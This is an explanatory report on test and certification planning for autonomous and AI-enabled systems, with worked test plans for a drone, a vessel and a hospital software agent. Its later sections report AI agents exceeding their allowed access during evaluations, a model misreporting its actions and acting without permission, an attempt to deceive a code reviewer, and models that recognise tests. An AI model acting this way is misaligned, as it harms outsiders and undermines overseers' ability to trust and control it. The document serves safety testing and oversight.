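The Department of Defense can also require another senior review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside what officials approved. These categories are a good checklist for any autonomous system, but "substantially" leaves room for argument, and a series of small updates could add up to a large change without any one of them requiring a review.

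The manual on testing AI-enabled systems requires more preparation. Before fielding, the programme manager must write down the criteria that will trigger new tests. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or environment, and a list of measurements to repeat as sensors, data feeds and threats change. Testers must record when and how often developers train each model and how the current version relates to those already tested. They must also support methods for detecting changes in the data and for returning to an earlier version if the new one causes problems. The Department of Defense lets each programme set its own trigger values.

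### Regression tests and monitoring

Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests after a change to find out whether anything that used to work has stopped working. For a retrained detector in the search aircraft, it could proceed as follows:

1. The team lists everything that differs from the approved version, including the training data, settings and onboard computer.
2. It marks every claim in the assurance argument that depends on one of these, including claims that share an assumption with it.
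3. It runs the old and new detectors on the same stored images and compares them image by image.
4. It adds tests for whatever the update was meant to fix.
5. It repeats some live searches, then installs the new version on one or two aircraft and keeps the old version ready.

The team has to compare the two detectors' results image by image because the average can improve even when an update introduces new faults. Suppose the old detector missed 200 people in 10,000 images and the new one misses 150. Of those 150, 60 may be people the old detector found. If most of those 60 are wearing dark clothes, the update has made the aircraft worse at finding people in dark clothes.

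Developers who see the same stored images after every update will gradually tune the detector to them. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to keep enlarging the hidden test set to cover more of the conditions the detector meets in use. Images from recent searches would be good additions, as long as developers don't also train on them.

Performance can also change when nobody touches the software. If a ferry company paints its lifebuoys the same orange as life jackets, the detector will raise more false alarms. Engineers call this data drift because the data in use have moved away from the test data.

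A monitoring plan needs a threshold that someone will act on. Suppose the operator normally corrects 2% of the detector's alerts. The coastguard could order a review whenever the operator corrects at least 10 alerts in a batch of 200. Each batch has less than a 1% chance of triggering a review if the correction rate is still 2%, and about a 77% chance if the rate has tripled to 6%, so the coastguard will probably notice a tripling within one or two batches.

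This threshold would not detect missed people, because an operator can't correct an alert that never appears, so the coastguard needs drills to measure how often the aircraft misses someone. If it finds all 29 dummies placed at random in the harbour, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. The Department of Defense recommends further testing after acceptance, including regular trials in realistic scenarios and "red teams" that try to make the fielded system fail. It warns that this testing takes staff and money for as long as the system is in service, and may interrupt normal operations.

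Systems that keep learning in use are the hardest to monitor. The Department of Defense describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers might barely notice the change until the vehicle will not cross a muddy field. Such a system can also suffer "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly all of its original training. Training for rare but important situations is most at risk, because ordinary use gives the system no practice in them. Test results for a learning system apply only to the system as it was when tested, so the team should schedule regression tests by date or hours of use rather than wait for an update.

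### Approving one task at a time

Under task-based certification, officials approve a system for particular tasks, so they can more easily see which approvals a change affects. For the search aircraft, they could divide a port search into flying to the area, scanning the water, confirming a find and returning. Each task would have its own measures, such as the time it takes or the share of dummies found.

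Approvals for different tasks can depend on the same component. If a vessel uses one detector both in the open sea and in harbour, retraining that detector puts both approvals in doubt. Each approval should therefore specify the software version as well as the task.

The Department of Defense says one benefit of task-based certification is the ability to respond to changing needs. However, its list of ways to deal with changing missions includes assurance cases, runtime assurance and testing after acceptance, but not task-based certification. The department also concedes that judging complex decisions can be subjective. Task-based certification is probably best for adding tasks in stages, and less useful for deciding whether an earlier approval still holds after an update.

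### Robotaxis in new cities and after updates

Robotaxi companies move into new cities and change their software often. Waymo opened its service in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, after its cars had driven tens of millions of miles elsewhere without a driver. The school-bus violations in Austin came soon afterwards, and people in Atlanta reported similar ones. The Austin school district said that at least five of the first 19 violations it reported happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo then recalled about 3,000 cars. By January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation, the district had counted more than 20 violations.

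The violations after the update are good evidence that a repair needs its own tests where the fault appeared. They don't show that the move to Austin caused the fault. Austin's buses carry cameras, and Waymo's cars may have made the same mistake in cities where they operated earlier without anyone recording it.

Conditions can also change where a system already operates. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where Waymo had years of experience. Waymo reported that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do, and so many arrived at once that the answers came late and cars blocked the streets. The software could mostly handle a junction with no lights, but the assumption that only a few cars would need help at the same time was wrong, and tests of a single car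 could not have checked it.

Updates also remove faults, so a rule that delayed every update would leave those faults in place for longer. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because they might hit gates and chains. It knew of 16 such collisions since 2022, none of which had injured anyone, and had already installed a fix across the fleet.

In November 2025, Waymo said that it compares its cars' driving in each new city with an established baseline, looks for local differences and adjusts the software to handle them. It also said that it was finding fewer differences with each city. This approach resembles the confirming flights in the port, and is reasonable if the comparison covers rare local situations as well as ordinary traffic. A count of the differences found in each city would be better evidence than the company's general statement. Recall records are also incomplete, because they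 include the faults that led to action but not the updates that caused no trouble.

### Full retesting or reuse of earlier results

The argument for retesting the whole system after every change is that changing one component can affect others. With a learned component, nobody can be sure which others a new version will affect, because nobody can trace how it reaches each output. The Department of Defense notes that learned components may need comprehensive tests of the whole system.

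A case from 2023 supports this concern. An uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network had passed the required airworthiness and safety checks when a team of experts studied it before the flight tests. According to the Department of Defense, they found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some of the issues concerned handovers between the software and the human pilot, which checks of either one alone could easily miss. But the team found the issues through a structured hazard analysis rather than by repeating every test, so the case also suggests that carefully studying the connections between a system's parts can replace some retesting.

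Supporters of modular reuse would keep the evidence for any component that hasn't changed, as long as its inputs and outputs stay within agreed limits. They argue that full retesting makes updates so slow and expensive that systems stay in service with known faults. Suppose the hospital cart has a fault that makes it stall on one delivery in 500. Repeating the 2,995 deliveries to test a repair would take 75 days, during which the old version would stall about six times. If the test took five days, the old version would stall less than once on average. The hospital could withdraw the cart during testing, but then its porters would have to carry all the blood.

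The Department of Defense partly accepts both arguments. It wants tests of the integrated system, but also lists the cost and delay of "overly burdensome or outdated" testing as a risk when missions change. Its recommended methods include separating critical software from the rest, which makes it easier to justify reusing earlier evidence. The X-62A team relied on a similar separation to keep changing its flight-critical software during test flights.

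Reusing earlier evidence is easiest to justify when engineers understand how the components affect one another. If developers change the cart's route planner and prove that no route can prevent the cart from stopping, the braking trials still count. But if they retrain one of fifty components that share learned signals, an unchanged interface is weak evidence that earlier results still hold. The messages may keep the same format and stay within the same limits but arrive in combinations that the other components have never received.

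Developers could measure how many faults they miss by relying on earlier evidence instead of repeating every test. After each update, they would run the reduced set of tests and record the result, then run the full set and count the new faults that only the full set finds. If they found no such faults in 59 similar updates in a row, they could be 95% confident that the reduced set misses a fault the full set would find in fewer than 5% of updates of that kind. They could also plant faults deliberately, such as a detector that reports a fifth of a second late, to check whether the reduced set catches them. Simulation makes both experiments practical, but developers would still need live tests after some updates because simulated tests would miss faults that appear only on real hardware.

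They would also have to record how long known faults stay in service while a repair awaits approval, and what harm those faults do. If a hospital cart has a dangerous fault awaiting repair, a reduced set of tests may be the safer choice, even if it misses a minor fault in one update out of 50. But one missed fault in a weapon could lead to an attack on civilians, and the weapon's owner can usually keep it out of service until the full tests are finished.

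## Three worked test plans, from a simple drone to a software agent

Planners have the most trouble with systems that are simple but dangerous, or complex but capable of little harm. If they considered only complexity, they would run a few quick tests on a simple drone that could kill a child and spend years studying a complicated boat that could sink but harm nothing else. If they considered only harm, the boat's owner could launch it with hardly any idea of how its software behaves. The three plans here cover such a drone, such a boat, and a software agent that is both complex and dangerous. Each plan must support the same top claim, that the system is acceptably safe and effective for its stated use.

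All distances, rates and sample sizes in the plans are illustrative, except for results from named sources. Most sample sizes come from the formula for trials without a failure, at 95% confidence.

### A delivery drone with one learned component

The drone carries parcels to marked pads in customers' gardens. It flies a fixed route, hovers ten metres above the pad, checks for people and lands. Its only learned component is a detector that uses a camera image to detect whether the landing spot is clear. Engineers wrote the rest of the software by hand. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes such programs as "just software", for which standard software tests are suitable.

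The drone may fly only by day, in dry weather and in winds of up to 10 metres per second. One supervisor watches ten drones from an office. Nobody could step in during the last two seconds of a landing, so the plan does not rely on the supervisor to prevent a collision.

The engineers first calculate how large an area the detector has to check. The drone descends at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. To stop above head height, about 2 metres up, it has to start reacting no lower than 4 metres. From there it would land in two seconds, and a child running at 3 metres per second covers 6 metres in that time. The detector therefore has to check a circle with a radius of 6 metres, and the owner has to exclude any garden too small to contain that circle. A slower descent would soften a collision but make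 the circle larger, because the child would have longer to run underneath.

The owner will accept a collision with a person on at most one delivery in 10 million. At a thousand deliveries a day, that is one in about 27 years. Showing this directly would take about 30 million deliveries without a collision, so the team splits the claim into three:

- Someone is inside the circle on fewer than 1 landing in 100.
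- The detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these people.
- A laser scanner misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the people the detector misses. The scanner follows a hand-written rule that stops the landing if anything in the circle is taller than it was in a stored scan of the empty garden.

Multiplying the three limits gives 1 in 10 million, even if the drone hits everyone whom both sensors miss. The team then runs its tests in this order:

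1. Engineers prove that the software orders a climb whenever either sensor reports a person, and they time the response on the drone's own computer. This costs little, and a fault found later could invalidate the flights.
2. A licensed pilot flies an ordinary camera drone to 1,000 randomly chosen customers who are expecting a parcel. If someone is inside the circle on at most four visits, the team can accept the limit of 1 in 100. The customers have to be expecting something, because people come out to meet a delivery.
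3. Testers run the detector on 2,995 new scenes with people in them, and it must not miss anyone. The mix of ages, clothes and postures should match what the pilot saw, with a different garden or person in each scene if possible. At 60 scenes a day, taking the pictures takes ten working weeks.
4. On a closed range, testers place dummies under the scanner in 299 staged scenes.
5. The drone breaks off 30 landings at full load in the strongest permitted wind. Engineers check that it never needs more than 2 metres to stop.
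6. The drone makes 46 real deliveries with an attendant beside the pad. If at most one fails, the team can claim that it completes at least nine in ten. A moved garden chair will also stop a landing, so a drone that is very safe could still be useless.

The weakest point is the multiplication, because if the detector misses a child lying in long grass, the scanner may well miss the same child. Testers should therefore look for scenes that make the detector fail, such as dark clothes on dark soil or a person half under a bush, and use those for the 299 scanner tests. The Department of Defense also says that learned components are hard to test partly because they are sensitive to small changes in input. The team can repeat a few hundred scenes with slightly different shadows or blur, but these repeats don't count towards the 2,995.

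The team is 95% confident in each of the three limits, so it can be only 85% confident in the combined limit if it makes no assumption about how the errors are related. Raising the confidence in each limit to 99% would raise the combined confidence to 97%, but would take about 50% more tests.

The plan leaves out a detailed simulation of the town because the drone makes few decisions on the way, and testers can test the detector with pictures they record using the real camera. It also leaves out tests in the dark and in rain, so testers have to check instead that the drone does not take off in those conditions.

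### A survey vessel with forty learned components

The vessel maps the bottom of a flooded quarry with sonar. Its 40 learned components identify rocks and weeds, predict drift, choose routes, ration the battery and monitor one another for faults. It works by day with nobody on board. The quarry has a locked gate and no other boats, and a propeller guard protects anyone who climbs the fence. The vessel is worth $300,000, so its loss would be an accident of "marginal" severity under MIL-STD-882.

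The owner will use the map only to decide where to dredge. If engineers used it to judge whether a quarry wall might collapse, a wrong depth could kill someone, and this test plan would no longer be good enough.

The team makes three sub-claims: that the vessel can't seriously hurt anyone in the quarry, that it finishes at least nine surveys in ten without a tow, and that its map is accurate to within 20 centimetres over at least 95% of the bottom. Inspectors can support most of the first sub-claim by checking the lock and the propeller guard before each survey.

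The Department of Defense recommends a test cycle that starts with single components, but for this vessel that would take far more trials than such a modest claim needs. If any component's failure ended a survey, and the components failed independently, each could fail on at most about 0.26% of surveys for the vessel to meet the claim. Showing that takes 1,138 trials without a failure for each component, or about 45,500 in total, and these trials would not show how the components affect one another. Completing 46 full surveys with at most one failure would support the claim directly and include those interactions.

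The team therefore puts the vessel in the water early:

1. Engineers first use a simple simulator to find faults that would waste days on the water. They delay the output of each component in turn, and then of every pair, which takes 820 runs. At one minute a run, the simulator finishes in under 14 hours.
2. The vessel makes about 20 surveys while engineers fix whatever goes wrong. It records every message between components, because otherwise nobody could tell which of the 40 started a problem.
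3. Engineers freeze the software, and the vessel makes 46 surveys at randomly chosen times, from random starting points. At two a day, this takes 23 days.
4. A crew in a rowing boat measures the depth at 59 random points spread over the surveys. If every depth is within 20 centimetres of the map, the accuracy claim holds.

The team leaves out mathematical proofs, a realistic sonar simulator and separate reliability figures for components. It tests a component alone only if the recordings suggest that it caused a failure. A rare interaction could still sink the vessel in its second year, but the owner would lose only a boat. This risk is reasonable only while the gate stays locked. If the owner wants to survey a lake with swimmers, the team needs new claims about people in the water, and the 46 surveys provide no evidence for those claims.

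The owner should also compare the conditions on each later survey with those in the tests, as the Department of Defense advises for any system built on learned models. For example, a dry summer could lower the water until weeds reach the propeller. Component tests become more worthwhile if the owner plans a family of vessels on the same software framework. The department says a shared digital test range, with reusable models and test tools, can greatly speed up testing for such a family.

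### A software agent with access to live systems

The agent repairs faults in the system hospitals use to order medicines from a wholesaler. It reads error logs, changes code and settings, and restarts programs. A bad change could keep a drug from a patient who needs it. The agent uses a language model to write its own commands, so nobody can list everything it might do.

The agent's operating conditions specify permissions instead of weather and terrain. The agent may repair only the ordering system. Every command goes through a gateway, a separate program that blocks any action not on a list of permitted ones. The gateway also saves the previous version of whatever the agent changes. The agent can't reach the internet, delete records or send messages outside the company, and an engineer reviews every change before it takes effect.

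The operating conditions also have to name the harness, which is the software that stores the model's notes, runs its tools and selects its input. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. A model's published score may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will perform with the same model in a different harness, and an agent needs new tests when its harness changes, even if the model stays the same.

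The wholesaler limits the agent to faults that a human engineer could fix within four hours, partly because there is little evidence about longer jobs. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, had only 5 tasks of 16 hours or longer among the 228 in its test suite. Even if an agent completed all five, testers could rule out only failure rates above 45%.

The team makes seven sub-claims and tests them in a closed copy of the ordering system:

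| Sub-claim | Test | Illustrative sample |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway blocks every command outside the permissions | Proof of the permission rules, then attacks by security staff | Four weeks |
| Fewer than 1 repair in 100 damages the system | Past faults chosen at random | 299 |
| The agent stops and asks when no permitted solution exists | Tasks that it can't finish within its permissions | 299 |
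| The agent ignores instructions planted in files and fault reports | Ordinary repairs with a planted instruction | 299 |
| The agent reports accurately what it did | Comparison of its reports with the gateway's log | All 897 runs |
| Reviewers miss fewer than 1 bad change in 20 | Bad changes hidden among good ones | 59 |
| Staff notice damage and restore the system within ten minutes, at least nine times in ten | Unannounced drills | 29 |

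The claims about asking and reporting correspond to failures in a real model. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken and pressed on with tasks without asking the user's permission. It did worse on tests of these behaviors than the previous version, so the wholesaler can't assume that an update will be safer.

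National AI institutes have worked out ways to score such tests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two models as agents in nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, and others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a malicious instruction. The rest were vague or carried a hidden risk, such as a request to write to someone who shares a name with another person. An agent that flatly refused a harmless task failed it, so an overly cautious agent could not score well. Two other models judged the results, and people checked their judgements. The wholesaler could likewise use a model to review 897 transcripts and have engineers check a random sample. For commands, though, the gateway's log is better evidence than any judge's reading of the transcripts.

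The 299 past faults also show how useful the agent is. If it repairs 240 of them, its true success rate is probably between 75% and 85%. But they can't show that it is safe enough. At 20 repairs a day, an agent that does damage in 1 repair out of 100 would do so about every five days. If reviewers miss at most 1 bad change in 20, a damaging repair would get past them at most once every 100 days. If staff then fail to restore the system in time in only a tenth of those cases, hospitals would notice a serious fault about once every 1,000 days.

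As with the drone, the multiplication may give too optimistic a result. A change that makes the system order ten tablets instead of a hundred could get past a reviewer and then go unnoticed by the staff who should restore the system. Some of the 29 drills should therefore use damage that is similarly hard to notice.

After the closed tests, the agent spends four weeks proposing repairs for real faults, and engineers apply the repairs by hand. The agent then gets access to a low-risk part of the live system, such as the supplier directory, and later to the rest. The team leaves out a search through every possible action, because nobody can define such a search. It also leaves out a million simulated repairs, because most would be variations on the same few hundred faults.

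### Containing the test

A drone that fails on a test range usually comes down inside the fence, but a software agent can harm people outside the test if its computer can connect to their systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

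The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the same month. It had set agents a security challenge in a simulated network and run it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its reviewer. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out of their test environment. The access was meant to let them download tools and to make the test match what a capable human attacker could do.

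These counts are too uneven to give a general failure rate. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the tenth was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none, but they averaged only about nine runs each, and nine clean runs rule out only a failure rate above 28%. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online. The trial formula requires independent runs, so the wholesaler should wipe its closed copy after each one.

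AISI's account of the causes helps with planning other tests. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, although other agents with correct instructions acted the same way. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had once judged the risk of internet access acceptable and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. General security monitoring, rather than a monitor built for the test, alerted staff, who then stopped every run within an hour.

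AISI has since decided that testers must justify internet access each time, watch runs as they happen and check that the intended solution works. It also wants testers to limit in advance what a misbehaving agent could reach. The wholesaler's plan therefore starts with containment. The closed copy has no connection to the internet or the live system and contains invented patients and passwords. Security staff try to get out of it before the agent goes in. The tasks with no permitted solution need the most care because they are designed to frustrate the agent.

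Tight containment makes a test less realistic. In the institutes' joint exercise, Seah and colleagues gave up some realism to avoid real-world effects, using only synthetic tools that simulated sending money or messages. The wholesaler loses less realism because it can copy most of its own software exactly and give the agent stored copies of the public code it needs. It can't reproduce the unexpected ways hospital staff enter orders, which is one reason for the four weeks of proposals on real faults.

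An agent may also recognise that a test setting is artificial, or wrongly conclude that a real one is. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, repeated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models, and advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. For the wholesaler, the greater worry is that the agent behaves well because it has recognised a test, in which case 299 clean runs could be weak evidence of how it will behave on the live system.

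Containment also takes time and computing power. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused workloads that could run code or reach the internet until their environments met a stricter standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff must then pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent that sends a command every ten seconds could send 360 in that hour. Such monitoring can limit a long campaign, but the gateway has to block a harmful command before it runs.

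In September an OpenAI model in training got limited internet access despite the new restrictions, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, that OpenAI has built a control that stops its research models within 35 seconds of an order. Someone or something still has to notice the problem and give that order.

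### The three plans compared

| Method | Drone | Vessel | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation before testing | Size of the clear circle | Battery needed for a survey | Permissions needed for each kind of repair |
| Large batch for one component | 2,995 scenes with people | Only to diagnose a failure | None, because the harness affects the result |
| Proof | Rule for breaking off a landing | None | Permission rules |
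| Simulation or closed copy | None | 820 runs with delayed components | 897 runs |
| Attacks by testers | None | None | Four weeks on the gateway |
| Tests of supporting staff | None | None | 59 hidden bad changes and 29 drills |
| Live tests under controlled conditions | 299 scanner scenes and 30 broken-off landings | About 20 surveys while engineers fix faults | None |
| Trials in real use | 46 deliveries with an attendant | 46 surveys and 59 depth checks | Four weeks of proposals, then a limited release |
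| Limit at run time | Laser scanner | None | Gateway |
| Records after approval | Every broken-off landing | Conditions on every survey | Every command |

*All sample sizes are illustrative.*

The drone is the simplest system but has the largest sample in the table, while the vessel, with 40 components, needs no large batch. The difference comes from the harm a failure could do, which determined how rare failures had to be. Complexity affected where each team could look for evidence. The drone's team could split its claim into parts and test each one thoroughly. The vessel's team had to test the parts together, which it could readily do because a failure did little harm. The agent's team can't predict the agent's behaviour from its parts, and failures on the live system could do too much harm for the team to test it there. The team therefore has to narrow the agent's use until the gateway,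 the reviewers and the saved versions prevent or undo most of the harm.

The tailoring procedure, hidden test cases and staged release work for the agent much as they do for physical systems. Software also has some advantages. The wholesaler can test the real program in a nearly exact copy of its surroundings, repeat a run from the same starting point and restore a damaged database, whereas an injury to a child cannot be undone.

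Other parts of the drone's test plan work badly for an agent. Engineers can predict the drone's braking between two tested wind speeds, but they can't predict an agent's commands between two tested faults. An agent may also recognise that a test is staged, which the drone's detector can't do. A backup can undo a bad setting but can't recall patient records that have already left the company, so the wholesaler blocks all of the agent's access to the outside.

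### Safety cases for AI models

Testing and training an agent can themselves be dangerous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, therefore called for requiring developers to argue for safety in structured documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run with the most capable models. In such a run, a model learns by trial and error, often while using real tools. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

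OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, use versions of the model in training to attack their own test environments, and keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions. They should also track how often the model recognises a test, and set a rate at which further progress is blocked. An alarm should be able to pause a run automatically. The guidelines don't cover use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

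OpenAI had gone further by 18 November. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and from there to release. These stages resemble the wholesaler's, with more access at each step. OpenAI also says that it now considers it responsible to train its most capable models without live internet access, and that it no longer relies on closed environments alone to contain them. But OpenAI is describing its own controls, and outsiders would need to see the safety cases to judge their quality.

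Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against using safety cases as the main way to slow AI progress. In the version he criticises, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He objects that much of the danger arises before deployment, for example if someone steals the company's methods. He also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects that auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, and that companies could carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

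OpenAI's September proposal partly answers the objection about timing, because it applies during training. The objection about theory is harder to answer. The Nimrod safety case misled people about an aircraft, and engineers understood aircraft far better than they understand AI models. Westover's argument is strongest against a general claim that a model is safe whatever anyone does with it, which no tests in the wholesaler's plan could support, and weaker against a claim about a narrow use, where most of the safety argument depends on a gateway that engineers can check.

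A safety case covers deployment only "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The wholesaler should therefore ask for the model developer's safety case but shouldn't adopt it as its own. The developer knows how it trained and contained the model, but only the wholesaler knows what the agent is allowed to access, who reviews its changes and how long a hospital can wait for a drug.
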